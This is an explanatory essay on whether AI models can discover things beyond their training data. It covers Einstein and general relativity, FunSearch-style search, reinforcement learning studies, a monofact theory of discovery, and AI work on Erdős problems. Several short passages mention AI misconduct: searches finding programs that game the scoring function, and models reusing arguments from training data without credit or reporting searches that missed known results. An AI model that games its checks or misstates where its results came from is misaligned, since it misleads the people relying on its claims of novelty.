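Newton's theory also conflicted with Einstein's special relativity of 1905. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity implies that no influence travels faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI checking the physics literature could plausibly have spotted a contradiction of this sort, much as it spots a bug in code, but he replies that finding a bug isn't the same as fixing it. History supports him, because the contradiction meant that physics needed a new theory but didn't determine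 which one. In 1912 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity, but it got Mercury's orbit wrong and wrongly implied that gravity does not bend light.

The third premise is true with a qualification. General relativity contradicts Newton's theory, so it cannot be validly deduced from a consistent version of that theory. But what counts as an axiom depends on where one starts. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, describe an objection based on work by Richard Feynman, who started from special relativity and quantum theory, assumed that a particular kind of massless particle carries gravity, and arrived at Einstein's equations largely by deduction. Nobody could have done this in 1907, because the quantum theory it uses did not exist. Still, Feynman's derivation shows that patient work from a different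 starting point may be enough to reach a principle that otherwise takes a leap.

### Could a model have done the rest?

Zahavy concedes that a model that started with Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and that derivation was most of the work. Einstein had the basic idea in 1907. By 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had a list of requirements for the theory, which Zahavy reduces to seven, and had very nearly written down the right equations. They rejected those equations because they thought the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity, but the mistake was in an assumption they had made about unchanging gravitational fields. Einstein spent two years on a worse theory before returning to the earlier approach. In November 1915 he submitted four papers in four weeks, the last of which contained the final equations.

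Zahavy suggests that a machine could have found the faulty assumption by dropping different ones and seeing what followed. This seems right, since seven requirements have only 128 subsets and a machine could try them all. Adding a requirement that isn't on the list is much harder, because the possibilities are endless.

There is some direct evidence that models can do deductive theoretical physics. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) describes how physicists used GPT-5.2 Pro to help show that certain interactions between gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, can occur under specific conditions, although physicists had long assumed they could not. Together with the recent proofs in mathematics, this makes the concession quite believable. Asking a current model to derive general relativity would prove nothing, because its training data contains the answer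 many times. A fair test needs a model trained only on texts that predate the theory.

The last stage of Einstein's work also slightly weakens Zahavy's second premise. By mid-1915 Einstein knew that his 1913 theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, and he took it as a triumph when his new equations gave the right one. The tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit therefore helped him complete the new theory, even though it couldn't have prompted him to look for one.

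### Does the jump need a body?

Zahavy's fourth premise comes from Einstein's recollections. Einstein said the happiest thought of his life was that a person falling off a roof feels no gravity. In a related thought experiment, a physicist stands in a sealed box as something pulls it through empty space at a steadily increasing speed. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor rises to meet them, and all seem to fall at the same rate. From inside, this is just like gravity, and Einstein concluded that it was the same thing.

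Zahavy thinks the imagined sensation was essential. He therefore recommends world models, which are AI systems that simulate an environment and let an agent act in it. The agent could cut the elevator's cable in the simulation and see what happens.

The sensation probably wasn't essential even in this case. If the box accelerates at a rate *a*, every loose object in it appears to accelerate towards the floor at *a*, whatever its mass. A student can work this out from Newton's laws on paper. Gravity also makes all objects fall at the same rate, so the two situations match for falling objects. Einstein went further and supposed that they match for everything else too, including light. A beam of light crossing the box would hit the far wall slightly lower than expected, because the floor moves up while the light is on its way. If the principle is right, gravity must bend light as well. Nobody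 can feel light bending in a room, so this conclusion can't come from bodily sensation.

A language model can also run simulations without a body. The models in Schema did roughly this when they wrote each game as a program and tried out plans inside it. A simulator built from Newton's laws will only return Newtonian results, but a world model trained on videos of falling objects has the same limitation, and so did Einstein's imagination, which contained only the physics he already knew. In each case, a simulation can at most make a pattern in known physics easier to see.

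Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that a good diagram can take the place of a body in abduction. Farmer focuses on "identity abduction", which means proposing that two things from separate fields are the same. The equivalence principle may be an example, because it treats gravity and acceleration as the same. In Farmer's documented case, an AI model looked at a figure from research on the lasting traces of gravitational waves. It proposed that the mathematical structure at the centre of the figure was equivalent to one that astronomers use to map unseen mass from the distorted shapes of galaxies, and then verified this. Farmer offers the case as a counterexample to the claim that abduction always requires a body, and one counterexample is enough for that. But a single case is little evidence of how often models can make such connections, and linking two existing structures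 is closer to recombination than to inventing a new one.

Balani and Panda use a different historical case. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed units, of size *E = hν*, where *ν* is the light's frequency and *h* is a constant. In their account, he did so because classical physics predicted that a hot object would give off infinite energy, and he did not imagine any bodily experience. Most historians of physics now reject the popular story that this prediction motivated him. Planck was mainly responding to new measurements that an existing formula did not fit. He found a formula that fitted them and then introduced the energy units to derive it. This makes Planck a poorer example of discovery without data, but his discovery still did not depend on imagining a bodily experience, such as being in an elevator.

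Balani and Panda think a system can invent a new axiom only if it uses more physical energy when it is wrong than when it is right, and they point out that a model uses the same energy on a false sentence as on a true one. Their point about models is generally correct, but they haven't tested whether making errors use more energy would help. Besides, an AI agent that has to start again whenever a verifier rejects its answer already uses more energy when it is wrong.

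So the fifth premise doesn't follow from Einstein's example. Even if he did rely on physical imagination, other scientists have reached new principles without it, and models have substitutes for some of what it does. Zahavy himself has since said that simply scaling up current systems might lead to new inventions in physics.

None of this shows that a model can make a jump as large as Einstein's. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) comes closest to measuring a small one. It tested models on problems with an obvious default answer, with and without added constraints that ruled that answer out. Three leading models gave the default answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, and the correct alternative in 159 of 162 trials with them. These models could abandon a habitual answer when the problem gave them a reason to, but Einstein had to find the reason himself in 1907.

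## How can a model get beyond its training data?

Whether or not a model could have made Einstein's jump, it can reach answers outside its training data in more ordinary ways. It can guess many times while something checks the guesses. Developers can use the same kind of check during training to reward correct answers. Even without checking, a model that has learned the patterns in its data will sometimes produce a true statement that the data didn't contain, along with many false ones.

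### Propose, check, keep, repeat

A model that almost never solves a problem may still solve it if it gets enough tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is:

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

Suppose each try has a probability *p* of success, and *p* is 1 in 10,000. A single try will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 10,000 tries and about 95% after 30,000. As a rule of thumb, reaching 95% takes about 3/*p* tries.

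Making many attempts only helps if something can recognise the right answers. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, 30,000 attempts will produce about three right answers. Picking one answer at random would still give a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and picking the most common answer would probably select a common mistake. Even a checker that wrongly accepts only one bad answer in 1,000 would let through about 30 of them along with the three right ones. Proof checkers and thorough program tests are so useful because they make far fewer mistakes than that.

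FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, turns this into a loop:

1. A person writes a program that scores any proposed solution, and an outline of a solver with one function missing.
2. A language model reads a few of the best versions of that function so far and writes a new one.
3. A computer runs the new version and scores the result.
4. The system discards versions that crash or break the rules, and stores the rest with their scores.
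5. The loop starts again, and high-scoring versions are more likely to appear in the next prompt.

FunSearch repeated this loop roughly a million times per problem, and in one case it found a better construction than the best one known to mathematicians. The language model's weights did not change during the search. The new information came from the scores, each of which provided a fact about the problem that may never have been in the training data.

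A model can reach a solution in far fewer tries if it keeps partial successes. Suppose a solution needs four improvements, and the model finds each with probability 1 in 10. If it has to find all four at once, it will need about 10,000 tries on average. If the score rises after each improvement and the model builds on the best version so far, it will need about 40. This requires a score that registers partial progress, which a checker that only returns "right" or "wrong" can't provide.

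The formula also assumes that tries are independent, and a model's tries usually aren't. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes how models asked for novel research ideas keep returning to the same popular parts of the literature. If a model repeats itself, 30,000 tries may be worth only a few hundred independent ones. FunSearch reduces the problem by developing several separate populations of programs, and it occasionally replaces the weakest populations with copies of programs from the stronger ones.

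AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, can rewrite whole programs of hundreds of lines instead of one short function. It also uses stronger models, and often needs only thousands of proposals where FunSearch needed millions. The rule of thumb predicts this, since a model that makes better proposals has a higher *p*. If *p* rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the number of tries needed for a 95% chance of success falls from 30,000 to 300.

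A search of this kind can only be as good as its scoring function. If a program can score high without solving the problem, a long search may well find it. In Weitzman's terms, automatic scoring lets people test far more combinations, but someone still has to write the scoring function.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning uses the same sort of check to change the model itself. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a verifier gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. The training algorithm then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. A widely used algorithm called GRPO decides how strongly to push each answer with this formula:

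*advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards*

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens on the problems where the model most needs to learn something new. If the model's chance of success is 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1 in 1,000 groups of eight will contain a correct answer.

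So it's natural to suspect that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries at each problem, before and after the training. If the training adds abilities, they reasoned, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve even in hundreds of tries. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on a collection of hard mathematics problems:

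| | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | Other problems, 1 try | Other problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training more than quadrupled the model's success rate on the first try at the training problems. But with 256 tries at each problem, the trained model solved slightly fewer problems than the base model. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in questions about images. In one comparison on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 questions and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

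Guessing doesn't fully explain the base model's success on AIME. Answers on this test are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the researchers allowed 1,024 tries per question, so random guessing would find the correct answer about 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, they read the base model's correct answers to the hardest questions. For five of the six questions they could classify, at least one answer had sound reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a random program won't pass a set of tests. In one batch of programming problems, the trained model solved one problem that its starting model had missed, and missed four that its starting model had solved.

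Yue and colleagues also estimated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. They found it quite likely, and concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. This part of their evidence is weak because it covers only two problems. They did find that a small model could solve a wider range of problems after training on a stronger model's written-out solutions. This takes the small model beyond its earlier training data, but only by adding more text to that data.

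### The replies of 2026

Later work gives the sceptics some support. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose first-try accuracy on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next words differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% on its own. With 256 tries per problem, the base model with substitutions solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

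It seems that the base model could already produce most of an answer and went wrong mainly at certain decision points. But 4% of an average hybrid answer is about 250 choices, and each affects everything the model writes afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's preferred word at those points, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Knowing what to choose at these points could reasonably count as an ability.

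In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled more of what their model knew beforehand. They invented an arithmetic with scrambled number names and taught copies of a small model to solve its problems by working forwards, by working backwards, or by either method at random. They then trained the copies on longer problems with reinforcement learning. Copies taught only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60% accuracy. Copies taught both reached at least 95%, because they learned which method suited which problem. No copy developed a method it hadn't been taught.

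The best evidence on the other side concerns combinations of skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that a model that can already perform two operations can learn through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other, and that this is a new skill. In the task, which their blog post *From f x and g x to f g x* illustrates, the model predicts what a string of letters becomes after a transformation. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a stricter test, in which the researchers knew everything their model had seen in pre-training. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new symbol puzzles that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more tries, a result that Yue and colleagues had looked for and not found.

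Skills that models learn this way can carry over to longer problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% when trained on single problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained a model on puzzles in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. The model learned to solve larger puzzles than it had trained on and to use arrangements of operations it hadn't seen, though it stayed unreliable on some lopsided ones.

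Problems that require an approach different from those practised in training seem to be harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on one kind of geometry problem by nearly 70 percentage points, from a starting point of 13%. On problems that required a strategy the model hadn't practised, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Cai and colleagues found a way around the problem of groups with no correct answer. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems close to the limit of what a model could solve in 256 tries, and trained it on a teacher model's solutions to them before applying reinforcement learning. Across five small models, this raised the share of problems solved in 256 tries by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that a model may need very little outside help to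 get past its limit, but not that rewards alone can add new methods, since those came from the teacher.

Most of these results are consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning can teach a model to choose between its skills and chain them in new ways, but seldom gives it a basic method it lacked. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do.

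For forecasting, making an existing ability more reliable can matter as much as adding a new one. Suppose a problem takes ten steps in a row, all of which the model can already do sometimes, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 40%. The chance of getting all ten right rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 9,500, so 30,000 tries would have about a 96% chance of producing at least one correct solution. The base model could in principle have found that solution too, but it would have needed 10 billion tries on average, too many to run in practice.

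The practical value of the training also depends on whether users have a verifier. In Yue's experiment, someone who could check 256 answers automatically might do just as well with the base model, but anyone who had to rely on the first answer would much prefer the trained one.

All of these experiments used fairly small models and modest amounts of training, so they are weak evidence about the limits of the strongest models of December 2026. Cai and colleagues cite other research in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did expand what a model could solve. AlphaGo Zero is also a precedent, since it became stronger than any human Go player without studying human games. Yue and colleagues answer that a language model has vastly more possible moves than a Go program, so it depends on its pre-training to find anything worth rewarding.

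### Facts that appear only once

Search and reinforcement learning can find the right answer only if the model already gives it some probability. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, try to relate that probability to a simple property of the training data.

The argument starts from an old statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species in the notebook, the method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species not yet recorded. The reason is that each of those 20 birds would have been a new species to someone who had seen only the other 99.

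Uzunoglu and colleagues apply this to facts. A *monofact* is a statement that occurs exactly once in the training data, and the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents, assuming one statement per document. A high rate suggests that many true statements are missing from the data. The researchers call the total probability of these statements the *missing mass*.

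In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used the same estimate to explain why language models generate false statements. A model is well calibrated if, roughly, the probabilities it gives to groups of statements match how often such statements occur. Such a model must give some probability to statements absent from its training data. Kalai and Vempala assumed that every unseen statement was equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, nearly everything new the model produced would be false, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and discovery would be practically impossible.

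Uzunoglu and colleagues drop that assumption for some of the unseen statements, which they call the *frontier*:

| Statements | Chance that one is true |
|---|---|
| Observed in the training data | Certain, by assumption |
| On the frontier: unseen, but plausible given the data | Between *α* and *β* |
| Arbitrary: all other unseen statements | Close to zero |

There is some independent evidence that a record can make certain unseen combinations more plausible than others. Artiles and colleagues broke research papers on language models into recurring ideas and trained a program to judge which ideas go together. Using only data from before 2025, they selected less than 1% of the possible combinations. This selection captured combinations from 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly novel combinations, the rate was only 3.24 times chance, even with an adjustment meant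 to favour unusual ideas. However, the test measured what researchers would publish, not whether the ideas were true.

### The exchange rate, the ceiling and the floor

A model that ventures onto the frontier will produce falsehoods as well as discoveries. If a fraction *γ* of its frontier statements is true on average, then:

*discoveries per falsehood = γ / (1 − γ)*

If each frontier statement has a 10% to 50% chance of being true, the model will produce between one and nine falsehoods for every discovery. It can improve these odds only by sticking to safer statements, which are likely to be less interesting.

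The theory then sets limits on the share of a model's statements that will be discoveries. Two more quantities are needed. The *calibration error* is how far the model's probabilities depart from the right ones. The *leakage* is the share of its unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, where almost everything is false. Without some terms that become negligible for large amounts of data, the limits are:

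*ceiling = β × (monofact rate + calibration error)*

*floor = α × (1 − leakage) × (monofact rate − calibration error)*

Suppose the monofact rate is 0.2, the calibration error is 0.05, the leakage is 0.6, *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.5. The ceiling is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and the floor is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.006. Out of 1,000 statements, between 6 and 125 would be discoveries.

At the low end, 150 of the 1,000 statements are not in the training data. Ninety of these are arbitrary, and practically all of them are false. The other 60 are on the frontier, and 6 of them are true. That makes about 24 falsehoods per discovery, compared with 9 on the frontier alone. The ceiling doesn't account for leakage, so a model that leaks this much would probably fall well short of it.

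### Testing the theory on materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the link between monofacts and discoveries by training two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on data with different monofact rates. In the materials task, a model received a list of chemical elements, some desired properties and the positions of the atoms in a crystal, but not which element was at each position. It had to name the exact formula. The training formulas came from a November 2024 copy of a large materials database, and the test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 copy.

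A monofact here was a set of elements that occurred only once in the training examples. The researchers built training sets with monofact rates from 0% to 100%, using 10,000 examples in a first stage and 4,000 with written-out reasoning in a second. With 16 tries per formula, gpt-oss-20b recovered these shares of the test formulas:

| Information in the prompt | No monofacts | 50% monofacts | 100% monofacts |
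|---|---|---|---|
| With atom positions | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without atom positions | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The gain from the lowest to the highest rate was about the same with the atom positions (6.5 percentage points) as without them (6.7). Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range of rates.

The DNA task was to find a single change to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would alter its activity in three human cell lines by given amounts. Each model trained on 20,000 examples and then on another 4,000 with reasoning. A sequence counted as a monofact if it shared no more than 150 letters with any other training sequence. Again, both models found more of the right answers as the monofact rate rose, whether they had one try or sixteen.

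To check whether discoveries increased with the monofact rate only because the data were more varied, the researchers made sets of 10,000 examples that always covered exactly 5,000 combinations of elements, and changed only how many combinations appeared once. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate, but the trend disappeared when the models trained on the same data three or five times. Calibration error had grown most where monofacts were most common, roughly as the theory predicts.

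Adding DNA examples with many monofacts slightly improved a model that was also learning about materials, but a model trained only on the DNA examples did much worse on materials and showed no trend. So monofacts don't seem to give a model a general ability to make discoveries.

The experiments are good evidence that monofacts help on tasks like these, but they don't confirm the theory's numbers. The theory's ceiling for a well-calibrated model with no monofacts in its data is close to zero, but gpt-oss-20b recovered 21.3% of the formulas. This is probably because the researchers controlled only the last part of its training. The model had already been trained on a great deal of chemistry, and nobody has measured the monofact rate of that data. The theory also describes what a model produces without a prompt, while these prompts contained strong hints. When the researchers removed everything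 from the prompts except the list of elements, the 27.8% fell to 13.9%.

Some of the theory's assumptions are unrealistic, since real documents contain many statements, some false. *α* and *β* are also hard to estimate in practice, so nobody can yet use the formulas to predict how many discoveries a model will make in a field such as immunology.

Even calling these results "discoveries" is generous, because other people had already recorded the answers. A formula that is new to the database may also have appeared in an older paper in the models' pretraining data. The researchers partly address this by showing that, before further training, the models assigned lower probability to the test materials than to the training materials. On the other hand, a model got no credit for proposing a different material that would have worked equally well.

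### What checking costs

In the low-end example above, 4% of the unseen statements were true. On average, somebody would have to test 25 of them to find one discovery. More generally, if a test is reliable and producing candidates costs almost nothing:

*cost per discovery = cost of one test / share of candidates that are true*

If one in 25 candidates is true and a computer can test each for one cent, a discovery costs 25 cents, and the 24 false candidates hardly matter. If each test is a laboratory experiment that costs $10,000, a discovery costs $250,000. Halving the cost of a test saves as much as doubling the share of candidates that are true, so a forecaster should give as much weight to the cost of testing as to the source of the candidates.

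When tests are expensive, a system can try to predict their results and run only the most promising ones. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model that proposes candidates with a statistical model that estimates how well each will do and how uncertain that estimate is. The system tests candidates that look good or would be especially informative, and updates its estimates after every result. After 200 evaluations in an antibody design task, it reached a binding energy 18.2% lower (lower is better) than a language model that relied on its own reflection. In a task to design molecules with several desirable properties, it beat both the language model and a standard statistical search by more than 60% on a combined measure.

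Even this approach needs someone to define a good result. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude discoveries for which nobody can yet specify the goal or how to evaluate an attempt. A system using this approach would have struggled to find general relativity in 1907, because Newton's theory would already have scored almost perfectly.

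## Where did the ideas in AI's mathematical discoveries come from?

By December 2026, AI models had proved enough theorems for people to examine the provenance of individual results, meaning where the ideas came from and whether the result or its key step was already on record. Mathematics is a good field for studying this because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about its origins.

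### A false alarm on Christmas morning

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website that marks each one open or solved. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He and a friend, Liam Price, had got it from GPT-5.2 and believed it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem by itself. A few hours later, Quanta Magazine reports, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that he had made such a mistake once before.

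GPT-5.2 may have remembered the 1977 paper or worked out the answer afresh, but either way it added nothing to mathematics.

"Open" on Bloom's site means roughly that he doesn't know of a solution. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and useful partial results for ten more. Some answers were in places where few researchers would look. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

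### Seven hundred "open" conjectures

Google DeepMind ran into the same problem on a larger scale. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini-based system attempt 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The system checked its own answers and discarded most of them, and mathematicians then graded 200 candidates. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 meaningfully answered the question. Many of the other correct answers relied on loose wording that made the problem trivial.

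Of those 13 answers, 5 seemed to be new and 8 were already in print. The researchers moved Problem 935 out of the new group after learning of an earlier solution, and Quanta later counted 4 new and 9 old. Later searches can reduce the number of answers considered new but not increase it, because they can only uncover more earlier solutions.

Dividing 13 by 700 does not give a valid success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, explains that the 13 mix proofs with successful literature searches, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were really open. Feng and colleagues themselves conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were hard.

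They also worry about "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data and neither its output nor its users credit the source. The survey's tally of AI work on Erdős problems suggests how often this might be a concern. In about half of the cases where people contributed little, nobody had identified comparable literature. In about a fifth, somebody found comparable literature only afterwards. In the rest, the AI openly built on known work.

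A separate DeepMind team reported in May 2026 that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each. The agent wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and this removed doubts about their correctness. But Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the 353 were formal statements, some of which were parts or variants of the same problem. The 9 successes covered seven problems. The agent unambiguously resolved four of them and settled a fifth under two readings of the word "density" but not under a third. The other two remain open.

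### How to trace an idea

The obvious way to check where a result came from is to search the literature. Finding it in print shows that it was already known, but failing to find it is weaker evidence that it is new, especially if few people have studied the problem. Even carefully curated collections of open research problems contain mistakes. An audit for *OpenFrontiers* (2026), one such collection, removed a group theory problem because the answer was already in the literature.

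Mossel's *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) adds that the public can't search companies' training data, where a known result may appear in another language or formulation. He describes how a user can then falsely claim a discovery without anyone lying, after the model reports that it searched and found nothing.

Specialists can also read a proof and say which earlier work each step resembles. This can uncover sources that the model didn't cite, but experts starting from a finished proof can find earlier work that resembles almost any step. A resemblance also doesn't establish that the model used the earlier work.

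A transcript, the log of prompts and the model's written reasoning, can reveal hints from people and dead ends in the model's reasoning. But companies seldom release complete transcripts, and a model can use an argument from its training data without citing the source. Mossel also wants to see the failed attempts, because a published success may be one of thousands of tries.

Finally, researchers can give the problem to a model again with its internet access switched off. If the model succeeds, it didn't look the answer up, though it may have memorised it. Mossel notes that companies keep updating their models, so repeating the original experiment exactly may be impossible.

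Mossel concludes that nobody can refute a claim that a model reasoned to a discovery unless its developer releases the training data, the training code, the model and the transcript. This goes too far, since someone refuted the claim about Problem 333 within hours, using a library. The evidence for novelty is also much better for a famous problem, because the people most eager to find a published solution would have had to miss it for decades. Mossel is right that none of this shows how much a model drew on existing work to reach its result.

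Adamczewski and Bloom tried to avoid some of these difficulties by choosing the problems in advance. In August 2026 they picked 68 open conjectures that Bloom considered among the most interesting on his site. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and no internet, though it could consult an offline library of papers dated up to 2022. Four models solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved two, then three more in further attempts with larger budgets. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

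Nobody had published answers to these five problems, so the model couldn't have recalled them. Astra disproved Problem 74 in all six attempts, using what seem to be three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of Problem 126 also seem to contain three. A model reciting one stored proof would be unlikely to produce such different arguments. But as Adamczewski and Bloom say, a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed can be enough to solve an open problem, so a solution doesn't necessarily contain an important new idea.

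### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if it is scaled well. On a grid of whole-number coordinates, 12 points lie at distance 5 from any given point, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and 16 points lie at distance √65. If the grid is shrunk until √65 becomes one unit, every point far enough from the edge has 16 others at distance one.

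With bigger grids and better distances, the number of partners per point keeps growing, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that the maximum number of pairs would be:

*n^(1 + o(1))*

Here *o(1)* stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. For some fixed *ε* above zero, it found arrangements with arbitrarily large *n* that have at least *n^(1 + ε)* pairs.

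Nine mathematicians checked, shortened and slightly generalised the proof in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Their version treats Erdős's grid as a set of Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a + bi* with whole *a* and *b*. Algebraic number theory studies many larger systems of this kind, called number fields. Roughly, the proof works like this:

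1. Take a number field whose integers form a regular grid in a space with *f* complex coordinates.
2. Find many numbers in the field that have size exactly 1 in every coordinate. Each can serve as a step of length one.
3. Collect the points of a suitably fine grid that lie in a bounded region. Many of these steps lead from one collected point to another.
4. Keep a single complex coordinate of each point. This gives points in an ordinary plane, and the steps still have length one.
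5. Repeat with larger and larger *f*.

If the region contains *n = A^f* points and each has *B^f* partners on average, the number of pairs is about *n^(1 + log B / log A)*. For example, if *A* were a million and *B* were 10, the exponent would be about 1.17. The difficulty is keeping *A* and *B* fixed, with *B* above 1, as *f* grows. In the simplified proof, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

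### What the model borrowed

Most of the ideas had already been published. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build infinite towers of number fields that stay well behaved as they grow. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to control the prime numbers in such towers. The method for finding steps of length one resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Other mathematicians had already used these towers to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. The new idea was to let the number of dimensions grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

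Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why specialists might have missed this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one number field and take more and more points from it. Every field then gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample. He thought of increasing the dimension but found it frightening to attempt.

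Bloom says a human discoverer would have needed time to work on the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, faith in other number fields, and knowledge of the relevant theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition independently, one in 10,000 would meet all four. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a group of suitable experts would have found the counterexample if they had put in as much effort as they later put into reading the proof, but she sees no reason anyone would have assembled them.

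Timothy Gowers proposes a way to measure how much insight a proof requires. Imagine giving an expert the shortest set of hints that would let them reconstruct it. The difficulty is then roughly:

*2^k + t*

Here *k* is the length of the hints in bits, and *t* is the time the expert needs once they have them. The formula has an exponential because an expert without hints could try every possible set. There are 1,024 possible sets at 10 bits and about a trillion at 40. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the standard grid, and to try fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers guesses, in what he calls wild speculation, that the total is fairly short and that Guth and Katz's proof of a related result, which used several surprising ideas, would need more. He would also have recommended the unit distance paper to the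 *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

Arul Shankar was more impressed by the model's originality. He read its reasoning and saw it try a vast range of approaches, mostly in search of a counterexample, before it reached the crucial idea and worked through it methodically. He concludes that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Wood says that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related work, and that the usual excuse of never having come across it is hard to make for a model trained on so much of the literature.

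Google researchers later gave the same problem to a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with internet access disabled (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, *Stellar Colosseum*, 2026). After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central architecture as OpenAI's proof. This is decent evidence that a model that knew the literature could have found the approach, much as Post's work suggests that Turing's idea was within reach in 1936. It is weaker evidence that the system wasn't recalling the proof from its training data, since only a training cutoff before May 2026 could rule that out. The researchers also knew by then that the conjecture was false, and on Gowers's account even a hint to look for a counterexample would have been valuable.

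The proof was useful to other mathematicians, wherever its ideas came from. Four of them, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

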